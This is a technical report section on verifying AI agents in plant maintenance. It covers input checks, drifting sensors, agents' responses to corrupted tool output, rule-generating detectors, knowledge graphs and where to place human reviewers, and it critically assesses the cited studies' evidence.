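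| Check | What the software compares | Error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset identity | The equipment name in the query with the one in the request | A query for the standby pump when the request names CWP-01 | The wrong pump, if the request says only "the cooling-water pump" |
| Time range | The first and last timestamps with the requested dates | Data from the wrong year | Correct dates on which the machine was off |
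| Row count | The number of readings with the number expected | Missing or duplicated readings | A complete set of meaningless zeros |
| Units | The unit of the readings with the unit of the alarm limit | Inches per second compared with a limit in millimetres | A wrong unit in the sensor's own record |

RADAR's check that a name exists is not enough to confirm that the agent is analysing the right equipment. The request must contain an exact equipment name that the software can look up in the plant's equipment register. If the wording fits two pumps, the agent should ask the engineer which one they mean before it fetches any data. The question takes a few seconds to answer and prevents an error that later checks are unlikely to find.

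A time-range check is the easiest to automate, and it would have exposed the mismatched dates in AssetOpsBench's published example. The software should repeat the check after every join, because a join can drop part of the period without raising an error, as happened with the missing year.

The sampling interval determines how many rows a table should have. A sensor that reports every fifteen minutes produces 672 readings a week. If a week's table has 600, some are missing, and if it has 1,344, each reading probably appears twice. In an example from Lei and colleagues, an account appeared twice in an early table, so a later join counted its spending as 20,000 instead of 10,000 and the company's total came out at 35,000 instead of 25,000. Duplicated hours could inflate a pump's running time or energy use in the same way. A count alone can miss a table in which ten readings are absent and ten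 others appear twice, so the software should also check that each timestamp occurs only once per sensor.

Unit checks need information that many tables do not contain. A column of vibration readings may contain only numbers, and none of the rules that Yan and colleagues describe deals with units. The plant would have to store a unit for each sensor and each limit, and the software would compare a reading with a limit only if their units matched or after converting one of them. The sampling rate needs a similar check against the recorded start and end times. If the agent enters twice the true rate, each window will appear to last half as long as those times indicate.

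Some of RADAR's checks would need adapting for sensor data. Its rule for text values works for pump names but not for vibration readings, because a column of measurements can contain thousands of different numbers. A plausible range, set by an engineer for each sensor, would be more useful. The query rules are written for SQL, but an agent would probably compute a vibration spectrum or run an anomaly detector in Python. RADAR records the inputs and outputs of Python code, but the checks that Yan and colleagues describe in detail do not examine the calculation itself. Checks on sensor data should therefore run on each step's input and output tables, whatever language the agent uses.

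The response to a failed check should depend on how certain the error is. A non-existent pump name or mismatched units justify stopping the analysis. A week of zeros may be correct for a machine that was off, so the software should report it and require the agent to explain it in the final answer. All four comparisons also depend on the readings being correct, so they don't protect against a faulty sensor.

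A plant can measure how well its checks work before relying on them. Engineers could take past analyses they know are correct and insert errors, such as swapping two pumps, shifting the dates by a year, duplicating a day of readings or changing a unit. The detection rate for each type of error is the share that the checks catch. Running the same checks on the unaltered analyses shows how often they would interrupt correct work.

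## Drifting sensors and corrupted tool output

Software that compares what an agent requested with what it received will accept every reading from a drifting sensor, whose readings gradually move away from the true value. The Swedish research institute RISE tested agents on this fault in a simulated sawmill, where they supervised a timber-drying kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor began to drift, none of the tested models identified the fault, according to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation without triggering an alarm. Limits on an agent's actions can block harmful requests but do not help it notice faults.

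### What the kiln trial can support

The magazine's report appears to be the only public account of the trial. It omits the models' names, the number of runs for each model, the instruments the agents could read, and the amount of sensor drift. It also gives no baseline, such as how a kiln operator or an ordinary alarm system handled the same fault. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the funding agency's page on the project behind the trial, lists work on AI close to the industrial process but does not mention the kiln. The project runs until April 2029, so a fuller account may still be published.

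In the trial, several models missed a drifting sensor in one simulated plant. The result gives little indication of how often this would happen elsewhere.

The most important omission is the list of instruments. If the drifting sensor was the only source of information about moisture, even an experienced engineer could not have found the fault from the data. If the simulator also reported, say, the timber's weight, the agents overlooked evidence they could have used. A plant would respond to the first problem by adding an instrument and to the second by changing the agent or its checks. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent is exactly as good as its tools let it see, which hints that instruments were missing but doesn't confirm it.

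RISE is working on adding metadata to industrial readings: what a sensor measures, where it is, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable in that process. The magazine's example is a temperature of 50 degrees, which is normal in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. This metadata should prevent many misreadings, but a sensor can drift for a long time while staying within the reasonable values. The sensor's location is more useful for detecting drift, because it helps establish which other instruments should agree with the sensor.

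### Why a drifting sensor looks healthy

A broken wire often produces a zero, a reading stuck at its maximum or a sudden jump, all of which simple rules catch. But if a moisture probe in drying timber drifts upward by 0.05 percentage points an hour, ordinary variation between readings can easily hide the change. Every reading is plausible, and the moisture curve keeps falling as expected. The error shows up only when the readings are compared with something else, such as a second sensor, earlier batches or a physical relation.

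One such relation is a mass balance: water that leaves the timber has to go somewhere. Take an invented kiln holding 20,000 kg of wood (not counting its water) and 10,000 kg of water. Moisture content is the mass of water divided by the mass of dry wood, so the timber starts at 50%. The target is 18%. The kiln condenses the water it removes, and a meter measures it:

moisture = (starting water − collected water) / dry wood

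After three days the meter has counted 5,300 kg, so the moisture should be (10,000 − 5,300) / 20,000, or 23.5%. The drifting probe shows 27.1%.

| End of day | Water collected (kg) | Moisture from balance | Probe reading | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 40.0% | 41.2% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3,800 | 31.0% | 33.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5,300 | 23.5% | 27.1% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6,500 | 17.5% | 22.3% | 4.8 |
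| 5 | 7,400 | 13.0% | 19.0% | 6.0 |

The timber reaches its target moisture shortly before the end of day 4. A kiln controlled by the probe is still drying it a day later, when its true moisture is 13%. Timber that dries too far can crack or warp.

The balance has its own errors, so the software needs a tolerance. Suppose the estimate of starting moisture could be wrong by 2 points and the water meter by 5%. Even with an accurate probe, these errors could produce a gap of up to about 3.0 points on day 2 and 3.3 on day 3. The actual gap is within the tolerance on day 2 but exceeds it on day 3, almost a day before the timber is ready.

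A gap shows that two measurements disagree, but not which one is wrong. A water meter that reads too high would have the same effect, and so would steam that the kiln sprays in to slow the drying. Someone can settle the question by weighing a few sample boards, drying them fully in an oven and weighing them again.

Other comparisons have different weaknesses. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes roughly 0.65 kWh, so an energy balance can be used to estimate the water removed, but heat losses and heat recovery complicate it. A second probe is easy to compare with the first, but two probes of the same make in the same hot, damp kiln may drift together. Records of earlier batches could show that this one is taking a day longer than usual, but that might also be because the wood was wetter at the start.

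This arithmetic isn't hard for a language model, so it matters more whether the agent looks for a second measurement when the one it has seems fine.

### When the correct data are within reach

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested this with data-analysis agents. A program between the agent and its tool runs the tool normally, then alters the result before the agent sees it. The source table stays correct, so the agent can recover by going back to the original rows. In one example, the user asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. Checking whether the amount is reasonable would not reveal this error.

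The main test had 118 tasks on small invented tables about subjects such as sales, inventory and clinics. Most have fewer than a dozen rows, so an agent could inspect a whole table in a single step. That makes checking much easier than it would be with a plant's records. Tao and Yin ran an OpenAI GPT model in three agent frameworks, which are software packages that connect a model to its tools:

| Framework | Success with correct output | Success with corrupted output | Accepted the wrong answer without noticing or checking |
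|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

The last column counts only runs in which the agent received a corrupted result, 74% to 86% of the total. Near-perfect success with correct output did not indicate that an agent would cope with a faulty tool.

How often the agents checked depended on the type of error. A check here means a new, relevant tool call after the corrupted result. Tao and Yin averaged the rates over nine combinations of framework and model, using GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B:

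| Error in the output | Agent checked | Agent recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Total or average multiplied by a factor | 21% | 22% |
| Entities swapped in a ranking | 17% | 17% |
| Wrong label on a value | 21% | 21% |
| Treatment and control groups swapped | 18% | 18% |
| Misleading retrieved evidence | 44% | 35% |
| Column meanings swapped | 46% | 46% |
| Outdated description of the data | 67% | 65% |

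An agent "recovered" if it gave the right answer after either checking or pointing out a problem, so recovery can slightly exceed checking. The two columns are nearly equal for six of the seven errors, which suggests that a check usually led to the right answer and that the agents' main weakness was not checking. But the columns don't show how often a check changed the agent's answer, because Tao and Yin did not record what it would have answered without one. The agents checked least when a number or a name was wrong, and those are the errors most like a bad sensor reading.

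Some agents also gave the right answer without checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a corrupted result in 40 of the 58 numerical tasks and made a proper check in about one. It still solved 47 of the 58, so even if it solved all 18 uncorrupted tasks, it must have solved at least about 29 of the corrupted ones. One likely reason is that the program often altered a single number and left the correct value elsewhere in the same output. Tao and Yin found this in all four corrupted runs of a small follow-up with one attempt per task. The success rates for corrupted output may therefore overstate how well the agents handle it.

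### An ordinary retry as the control

A natural remedy is to run the agent twice and have the second run verify the first. Tao and Yin compared two versions of this with an ordinary retry, in which the second run receives the same question and knows nothing of the first. In all three methods the second run's answer is final. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks:

| Method | What the second run receives | Success with corrupted output | Average time |
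|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | No second run | 89% | 17 s |
| Ordinary retry | The question only | 100% | 36 s |
| Review | The first answer, as a claim to check | 90% | 34 s |
| Review with checklist | The first answer and a list of things to check, such as units and labels | 97% | 40 s |

The retry, intended as a control, did best, beating the single run by 11 points (95% interval about 6 to 17). The program corrupted only one result per task, normally during the first run, so later tool calls could return correct data regardless of the instructions. Asking again worked at least as well as the checklist, which would have looked like a successful verification method without the retry for comparison.

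The low score for plain review is probably partly due to grading errors. An automatic grader produced these figures, and it agreed with two human graders on 96% of 200 runs. In six of its eight mistakes, it marked a correct answer from plain review as wrong. On the 20 tasks in the main part of that comparison, human grading raised plain review's score from 80% to 100%, the same as the retry's. So the results show no clear advantage from reviewing an earlier answer, but they don't show that it does harm.

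Tao and Yin also ran 16 tasks in which the program could corrupt a result in each run. Success fell slightly for all three methods, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The single run had already solved all 16 tasks with corrupted output, so a second run could not improve on that result.

A stricter experiment used 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, and the tool returned each number in three formats. When the program altered the number in only one format, Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly. When it altered all three, the model got none right. Tao and Yin then ran two retries and two reviews of each of those 24 failures with a correct tool result, and did the same with the corrupted result, supplying the result afresh every time. All 48 retries and 47 of the 48 reviews succeeded with the correct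 result, but all 96 runs with the corrupted result failed.

Those 96 runs are the most worrying part of the paper because correct evidence was still available. The program altered only the answers to one particular query and left the raw rows and other calculations unchanged. If the tool gave 210 as the average of 200 values, for example, the agent could have asked for their sum, found 33,600 and worked out that the average was 168. The instructions warned that tool output might be inaccurate, and each run allowed up to six requests to the model, but no agent obtained a result from such an alternative query. The general warning was a poor safeguard in these runs, although they used only one model, which was not among the strongest of 2026, and a better one might have looked further.

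Checking also fails when the check returns bad data. In another set of 1,572 runs, the program could corrupt results repeatedly, with a probability between 25% and 100% each time. The grader found 101 runs in which the agent checked and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the grader could match only one of those to the correct answer. Most of these agents probably did not ignore good evidence, because their checks had not produced any.

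### Independent evidence, and a reason to consult it

Retrying works well for a temporary fault, such as a tool mislabeling one result, but it doesn't help with a drifting probe, because the stored readings are wrong and every new calculation starts from them. Tao and Yin note that a check can use a new tool call and still depend on the same source, but none of the 133 tasks in their original collection offers a check against a different source. An agent could therefore score 100% on all of them and still ruin the timber by relying on a drifting probe.

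The kiln therefore needs a measurement that does not depend on the probe. For each important sensor, a plant can list the other instrument or balance that would reveal drift. Some sensors will have no such check, and the agent should report their readings as unverified rather than call the sensors healthy. The plant can then decide whether the risk justifies another instrument or more frequent calibration.

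The 96 failed runs are a good reason not to rely on the agent to check a second measurement when one exists. The water balance takes a few lines of code and the same inputs every day, so software can run it on a schedule and send any disagreement to both the agent and the operator. The agent can still help investigate the cause. To test the check, engineers can insert drift into an old batch and count the days until the software reports it.

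A repeat of the RISE trial could separate the possible causes of failure. One group of agents would see only the drifting probe, a second would also have access to the water meter, and a third would receive the result of the balance every day. If the agents with the water meter found the drift, the original trial may have lacked an instrument. If only those that received the daily balance found it, the agents had the evidence and did not use it. An ordinary alarm on the balance, with no agent, should run on the same batches, because it might do as well.

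## Argos and knowledge graphs: fixing the computation in advance

The kiln's daily water balance is a fixed computation, so engineers can test it on old batches before they rely on it, and the same data always produces the same output. A language model that judges the readings directly may give a different answer each time. In *Argos*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran one such detector ten times on a record with three anomalies. No two runs flagged the same points, and a majority vote would have missed all three anomalies. That detector used an old model, but in *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning*, Zhang and Jain (2026) could not fully reproduce the results of newer models either.

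Argos, developed at Microsoft and two universities to monitor cloud computers, uses a language model to write detection rules as Python code during a training phase. Only the finished code runs on live data.

### How the agents write a rule

An Argos rule is a function that takes a series of readings and labels each one normal or abnormal. Three agents produce it from past data in which people have marked the anomalies. The first agent studies a stretch of this data and proposes a rule. The second runs the rule on dummy data and fixes it if it crashes. The third tests it on separate labelled data. If the rule does worse than the previous version, the third agent receives the changes in the code and examples that only the older version got right. It then revises the rule or restores the old one.

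Between 93% and 95% of the rules ran without the second and third agents, but most were poor detectors. In an early test on KPI, a public dataset from five internet companies, rules written without these agents had an average F1 of 0.129, compared with 0.819 for the best neural network. Adding the two agents multiplied the average F1 by 3.8 on KPI and by 11.3 on a Yahoo dataset, but only by 1.2 on Microsoft's own data. Reviewing rules this way requires labelled data, which an agent writing new code for a live question does not have.

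Argos can also combine its rules with a detector that a company already uses. Rules trained on anomalies the detector missed can only add alarms, and rules trained on its false alarms can only cancel them. Cancelling alarms is riskier. With only the cancelling rules, average recall was slightly lower than that of the best earlier detector on all three datasets (0.697 against 0.726 on Yahoo, for example), so the rules probably silenced a few real anomalies. A plant could log every cancelled alarm for an engineer to review, or use only the alarm-adding rules when monitoring for serious faults.

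### Reading and testing a rule

One published rule checks for sudden jumps and long runs of extreme values. The existing detector alone found one of the three anomalies in the test data, and with the rule added it found a second.

The comment above the second condition gives more than ten consecutive points as its example of a long run. The code does something slightly different. Here is the same logic rewritten for a pump, with one vibration reading a minute and an invented limit of 7.1 mm/s:

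```python
# Alarm if vibration stays above 7.1 for more than 10 readings
def check(vibration):
    alarm = [0] * len(vibration)
    high = [v > 7.1 for v in vibration]
    for i in range(len(high) - 10):
        if all(high[i:i + 10]):
            alarm[i:i + 10] = [1] * 10
    return alarm
```

An engineer can check this without following every line, by running it on short records for which the right answer is obvious:

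| Test record | Result the comment implies | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 high readings in the middle | No alarm | Alarm |
| 11 high readings in the middle | Alarm | Alarm |
| 10 high readings at the end | No alarm | No alarm |
| 9 high readings at the end of one file and 9 at the start of the next | Alarm | No alarm |
| 19 high readings, with the tenth missing | Alarm, or a warning about the gap | No alarm |

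The code needs only ten high readings, not eleven. Its loop also stops one step early and never tests the last ten readings of a record, so in the third row the two mistakes cancel out. The last row fails because a missing value does not count as high. None of these mistakes causes a crash, and a test on labelled data would reveal them only if it included such cases. The language model wrote both the comment and the code, so a clear comment is not evidence that the code is correct.

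Keeping rules short makes this kind of testing easier. *CodeAD* (2025), which generates rules for computer logs, warns that putting every pattern into one function can cause more errors in the generated code.

### Accuracy and speed

The table compares Argos with the best earlier detector on each dataset. The F1 score uses a version of point adjustment that counts each anomaly once but every false-positive point separately, so false alarms lower the score more than they do under ordinary point adjustment. The times are for a whole test set.

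| Dataset | F1, earlier detector | F1, rules alone | F1, rules and detector | Time, earlier detector | Time, rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPI | 0.819 | 0.890 | 0.897 | 2.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Yahoo | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 67.4 s | 2.0 s |
| Microsoft | 0.724 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.9 s | 0.6 s |

Gu and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.5 to 34 times for the rules alone. The combined system also has to run the existing detector, so it cannot be faster than that detector. On average, the rules alone are almost as accurate as the combined system. On one KPI metric, however, the rules alone scored 0.67, while the existing detector and the combined system both scored 0.99.

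The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Gu and colleagues trained each set of rules five times and reported the best result, so Argos got some benefit from luck. They also left out 8 of the 27 KPI metrics for having too few anomalies. Plants often have few recorded faults, so the excluded metrics may have been the most like plant data. In a revised *Argos*, Gu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a step that occasionally changes a rule drastically. They also tested a fourth dataset, on which Argos scored only 0.547, though this was still 5.2% better than the best competitor.

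Lin and Hua (2025) ran the test closest to plant equipment in *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation*. They gave the language model the physical meaning of each sensor in a building's heating and ventilation system, and reported an F1 of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for Argos. But their results for two other detectors match the Argos paper's KPI results to the last digit, although the data are different. The comparison is not reliable evidence until someone explains this match.

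Amazon has used a similar method in production to monitor stock levels. On 10,000 products, Zhang and Jain's rules achieved an F1 of 92% in four seconds. Claude Sonnet 4, judging charts of the same data directly, achieved 96% but took about five hours. Its lead may be exaggerated, because language models also produced the labels, which people then reviewed.

A language model may not need to write the rules. *RAD* (2026) used one to refine rules found by a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. The refined rules did better than the originals on one dataset but were only competitive with them on two others. Gu and colleagues did not compare Argos with an automatic rule learner such as a random forest.

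### Equipment and events as a graph

Many maintenance questions are about counts or connections, such as how many alarms a chiller had last year or which sensors could reveal overheating. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru moved AssetOpsBench's data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. The graph holds 11 machines, 110 sensors, 12 failure types and 6,256 events. Edges link each sensor to its machine and to the failures it can reveal, so finding the sensors for overheating means following one type of edge.

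They also added edges for dependencies that were not in the original data, such as an air handler that needs a particular chiller. If one of a chiller's edges is wrong, every answer about the effects of that chiller failing will include a wrong machine or leave out a right one.

The language model receives a description of the graph, with example values and sample queries, and translates the question into Cypher, a query language for graphs. The database then does the counting and follows the links. If the query crashes, the model receives the error message and can try once more. The model then puts the result into words. With GPT-4.1, this method passed 116 of 139 tasks (83%), and two older models did almost as well. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compare this with the original benchmark's 65% and conclude that how the data are stored matters more than how the agents are organised.

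### Did the graph cause the improvement?

The two results differ in more than the use of the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the 65% to GPT-4, but in the published benchmark it is GPT-4.1's score, and Patel and colleagues do not list GPT-4 among their models. Comparing GPT-4.1 with and without the graph removes this mismatch, and the tasks are nearly the same (139 of the 141), but the scoring still differs. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru applied the original grading criteria, GPT-4.1 scored 71% with the graph, which reduces the gain from 18 points to 6. Even the 6-point gain is uncertain, because they used GPT-4o as the judge and Patel and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick.

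The instructions to the model also had a large effect. With the first version, the graph system passed 55% of tasks, ten points below the original benchmark result. The description of the graph had given the model the wrong property names. Two rewrites raised the pass rate to 78% and then 83%. The model therefore needs an accurate description of the graph's contents as well as the graph itself. The rewrites were tested on the same 139 tasks, so the final score may partly reflect tuning to those tasks.

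Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they changed the query language, the prompts and the description of the data along with the storage. They have not tested an ordinary relational database queried in SQL, a test that would show whether a plant that already has one needs a graph. Their results come from a single run, and they make the graph database they used.

### The 467 tasks

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's system scored 467 out of 467 on the larger version of AssetOpsBench without using a language model. They wrote handlers, ordinary code that recognises a type of question by its keywords and returns an answer. The result therefore cannot show how well a language model chooses or writes queries. They also ran no other system on these tasks, so it cannot show whether a graph works better than other storage.

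On the smaller set, the handlers passed 137 of 139 tasks in an average of 63 milliseconds, but 53 of the 139 answers came from knowledge written into the handlers rather than from the graph. The larger set includes 88 tasks about the failures of ten types of machine that are missing from the graph, and the handlers again relied on built-in knowledge.

The pass mark also seems lenient. All 75 tasks on topics such as remaining life passed, although Mandarapu and Kunkunuru say that the actual predictions would need analytical models that the graph does not provide. The average score fell from 0.889 on the smaller set to 0.781 on the 152 tasks in the benchmark's original categories, yet the pass rate rose from 99% to 100%. The perfect score mainly shows that programmers can write a handler for every type of question when they know the types in advance.

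### When a fixed computation fails

A fixed rule can make the same mistake every time. One rule in Argos flags readings more than three standard deviations from the record's average. This works well for brief spikes. But suppose a pump's vibration jumps to a higher level and stays there for a share p of the record. Even if the readings are otherwise constant, the high ones lie only

z = √((1 − p) / p)

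standard deviations above the average. At p = 0.1, z is exactly 3, so the rule misses any such shift that fills a tenth of the record or more. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, an equivalent hand-written rule had an F1 of 0.99 on a metric with spikes but 0.17 on one with a lasting shift. Argos responds to this problem by writing separate rules for different metrics, testing them on labelled data and keeping the existing detector. These are sensible measures, but they cannot guarantee accuracy on kinds of faults missing from the labelled data. A repeatable mistake is at least easier to investigate: an engineer can reproduce it, correct the rule once, and rerun it on old data to see what else it missed.

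Rules also go out of date. If a plant runs a pump at a new speed, its normal vibration changes, and the old limit may cause constant alarms or none. Argos can train new rules cheaply, at $5 to $10 in model fees for fifty rounds, calculated from the published cost per round. Obtaining labelled faults from the new conditions is harder and could take months. Gu and colleagues did not test how their rules age. Zhang and Jain came closer, with five successive weekly tests that included a holiday surge. Their rules held up better than two machine-learning models trained on the same labels, but one holiday in shopping data is weak evidence about machinery. A plant could rerun each rule monthly on recent healthy data and retest it after any planned process change. The graph can also go out of date, and will give wrong answers if someone replaces a pump without updating its record.

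Unforeseen questions are a bigger problem for handlers than for queries written by a model. Even so, model-written queries passed only 8 of 20 tasks in one group that needed several specialists, because the other 12 required forecasting or anomaly detection, which a query cannot do. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru propose passing such tasks to a separate analytical model. When facts are missing, they let a language model add nodes to the graph and label those nodes as model-generated. An LLM judge accepted 72 of 88 answers based on these nodes. The label helps an engineer trace a wrong fact, but the graph will keep returning that fact until someone removes it.

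The model can also write a valid query for the wrong question. It might count all of a chiller's events, including routine work orders, when the engineer asked only about alarms. The extra attempt that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru allow does not help here, because the query runs without an error. A plant could restrict the model to a few dozen tested queries, with blanks for the machine and dates, and show the engineer which one the model chose. The model would also need a way to report that none of the queries fits. Neither paper tests this design.

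A plant can keep the language model out of the decision to raise an alarm. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) uses fixed rules to detect anomalies in an industrial control system, and GPT-5-mini only explains the results. A bad explanation could still lead an engineer to check the wrong pump, but it could not stop the alarm.

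## Human review of agent findings in working plants

A wrong explanation does little harm if the engineer who reads it notices the error before acting on it. Companies that use agents in plants rely heavily on this check. At a Daikin commercial air conditioner factory in Sakai, Japan, a technician who finds a failed pump or valve can use a tablet to ask a Hitachi agent to suggest causes and repairs. The technician then has to judge whether the suggestions make sense. Hitachi (2025) announced the trial in April, and the public accounts of it come almost entirely from the company.

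### Why past cases were not enough at Daikin

The first version searched manuals and maintenance records for similar cases and gave them to a general-purpose language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG* (Yoshimura and Nonaka, 2026) reports that the model could handle known problems, such as a refrigerant leak, but had trouble with less familiar ones. When refrigerant was charging slowly, which resembled an earlier failure, the model identified a clog but could not locate it. When a cylinder overfilled, which was a new problem, it wrongly attributed the fault to a sensor and recommended calibrating it.

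According to Yoshimura in *‘Sensing’ plant floor disruption?*, serious failures rarely repeat, because engineers add countermeasures after each one, which change what the next failure looks like. A plant's records are therefore most informative about problems that engineers have already dealt with.

Hitachi added a knowledge graph, made from the equipment drawings, that shows how tanks, pumps, valves and sensors connect. It also added a fixed procedure for finding causes, adapted from an accident analysis method called STAMP/CAST. In this procedure, the agent models how the parts control one another, examines each part's role in the failure and then proposes actions.

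In one example, a weighing cylinder took in 530 grams of refrigerant instead of 500. The similar case on record involved a different cylinder that had been underfilled because of a worn valve. With only the records, the model blamed an unspecified valve. With the drawings and the procedure, it named two solenoid valves and one automatic valve. Yoshimura and Nonaka say that this identified the cause and its location, but the model gave two hypotheses covering three valves, and the paper does not say which valve was at fault. The technician still has to find the faulty valve, though checking three named valves is much quicker than searching through dozens.

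The graph needs review too. Moriyama, a science writer who interviewed Yoshimura for a sponsored article, reports that people still read the drawings and enter the parts and connections by hand. Someone should check the graph against both the drawings and the pipes themselves, because the drawings may be out of date.

### What "over 90%" counts

Hitachi claims that the agent finds causes and corrective actions within 10 seconds at an accuracy of over 90%. According to a footnote, the accuracy figure comes from two experienced technicians, who rated the agent's answers on a five-point scale for "five failure situations for five types of equipment". That could mean five cases or 25. Even if there were 25 and the agent got 23 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 74% to 99%.

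Yoshimura and Nonaka describe the 90% as recall, up from 67% for the version with records alone. Recall here is the share of the experts' answers that appear anywhere in the agent's output. It does not penalise wrong suggestions, so an agent that listed every valve on the line would score very well. A technician would also want to know how many suggestions the agent makes per failure and how often the first one is right.

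The figure also predates the trial. Hitachi published it as the trial was starting and attributed it to a preliminary test, but Yoshimura later presented it as a result of the trial. None of these accounts reports how many failures technicians diagnosed with the agent in daily work or how often they followed a wrong suggestion. Daikin's maintenance experts said the agent was as accurate as an average worker and sometimes better. Their feedback is useful because they know the equipment, but Hitachi chose which comments to publish. Hitachi released a commercial product in February 2026, which shows confidence in the agent but adds no evidence about its accuracy.

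### Infineon's agents for failed chips

In *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025) describe agents they built to help failure-analysis engineers at the chipmaker Infineon work out why chips fail. The agents search past jobs and an internal wiki, and can run an image model that looks for voids in a chip's moulded casing. The engineer sees every intermediate step and each tool's output next to the final answer.

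The test covered a step-by-step agent and one that writes a full plan but revises the remaining steps after each result. The second design is a compromise that the AssetOpsBench comparison did not include. The test used 15 questions and more than 2,000 runs, and a language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

| Design | Best configuration | Average of configurations | Time per run |
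|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 3.25 | 2.63 | 3.5 min |
| Plan, then revise after each step | 3.07 | 2.83 | 14 min |

Dobrovsky and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step agent was faster and produced better answers. The results clearly support the claim about speed but not the one about quality, because the replanning agent had the higher average score. Searching a document collection before the step-by-step agent started raised the best score to 3.6. All the models were old by 2026 standards, and the grader, Mixtral 8x7B, was also the model behind many of the agents it graded. The early scores depended more on the question than on the configuration.

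Dobrovsky and colleagues also describe the system as robust enough for deployment, mainly because every configuration ran reliably and reported timeouts. This is little more than an execution success rate. During development, when the instructions included worked examples, the models often copied details from them, such as job numbers, into their own results. Engineers need the trace because they can't tell that a job number was copied without opening the record. Dobrovsky and colleagues did not test whether engineers notice such errors, and they call for user studies.

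### What companies say they check

TechTarget describes a 2026 qualitative study of industrial AI adoption in which firms struggled with verification and with outputs that vary from run to run. The study is probably *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which reports the same barriers. Its findings come from interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies about software engineering, so they apply only indirectly to the analysis of plant data. Recruitment through professional networks favoured people already interested in AI.

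Seven of the companies used AI only as an assistant in production. Four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs and faults, and one ran several agents together. Participants said that automated tests catch some faults but cannot show that an output does what its user intended. All four companies with limited agents therefore required a person to verify the results, and one safety-regulated company required two reviewers for code. Two participants said they could write code for complex or niche tasks faster than they could check the agent's version.

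One safety-regulated company was experimenting with agents that assess the risks of malfunctions. A person made only the final evaluation, to avoid biasing the earlier steps. However, the reviewer's judgement is not independent of the agents, because the reviewer starts from their finished table.

For *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) conducted 33 interviews at 28 companies and agencies, including NASA, Siemens and GE Vernova. They found that human verification was non-negotiable in safety-critical work. Many interviewees were used to tools that always give the same output for the same input. An engineer at a defence robotics company wanted to be able to trace a malfunction to the line of code that caused it, which is much harder with a language model.

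Firms test the AI on cases with known answers, log its actions so that someone can replay them, and require it to show exactly what it changed. An Autodesk engineer described keeping safety-related facts in a knowledge graph so that the system retrieves them the same way every time. A manager at a defence contractor said that AI decisions go through the same checkpoints as human ones. Those checkpoints are a sensible start, but they were designed for the pace and mistakes of human engineers, and a NASA engineer expected to need additional reviews as design work speeds up.

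Both studies record what people say about their own companies, and neither counts the errors that reviewers caught or missed. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of agents in software development, finds that firms mostly confine agents to actions the firms can check. Checking is harder in anomaly detection because a wrong "healthy" verdict on a bearing may go undetected for months, whereas a faulty program fails its tests within minutes.

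### Where to put the reviewer

A plant can have people approve the method before deployment, approve each finding, or supervise the running agent with the power to stop it. Each arrangement catches different errors:

| Point of review | Can catch | Will probably miss | What the reviewer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, before deployment | Wrong units, inverted scores, a threshold that produces too many alarms | The wrong pump in a later request, a sensor that starts to drift | The code or rules, the threshold, results on known faults and healthy periods |
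| Each finding | The wrong pump or dates, a distorted signal, a diagnosis that does not fit the machine | Faults the agent never reported | The raw signal, method, threshold and counter-evidence |
| Running agent | Repeated or spreading errors, such as a burst of needless work orders | A single plausible mistake | A live log of actions, the machine's state and what will happen after a stop |

Approving the method works best for a fixed rule like those Argos produces. An agent that writes new code for every question has no single method to approve. The plant can only approve the agent's tools and limits beforehand, so it has to rely more on checking the findings.

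If an agent reports only "outer-race damage on pump CWP-01, 92% confidence", a reviewer can do little more than trust it or not. The agent should also show the vibration spectrum, with the sensor's name and the dates, so that the reviewer can tell if the data came from the standby pump. The sampling rate and shaft speed let the reviewer check whether the agent looked for damage at the right frequencies. The agent should state the alarm limit with its unit and the margin by which the reading exceeds it. It should also have to search for counter-evidence, such as the same peak on a neighbouring pump, which would suggest a shared source of vibration rather than a damaged bearing. It should report what it checked, even if it found nothing.

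NVIDIA has published a design for an agent that investigates alarms and hands over an observation, a likely cause, a remedy, a recommended action and the trace, but no counter-evidence. High-confidence findings that comply with the plant's policy are flagged for automatic dispatch, and the rest go to a technician. NVIDIA gives no error rates for the design.

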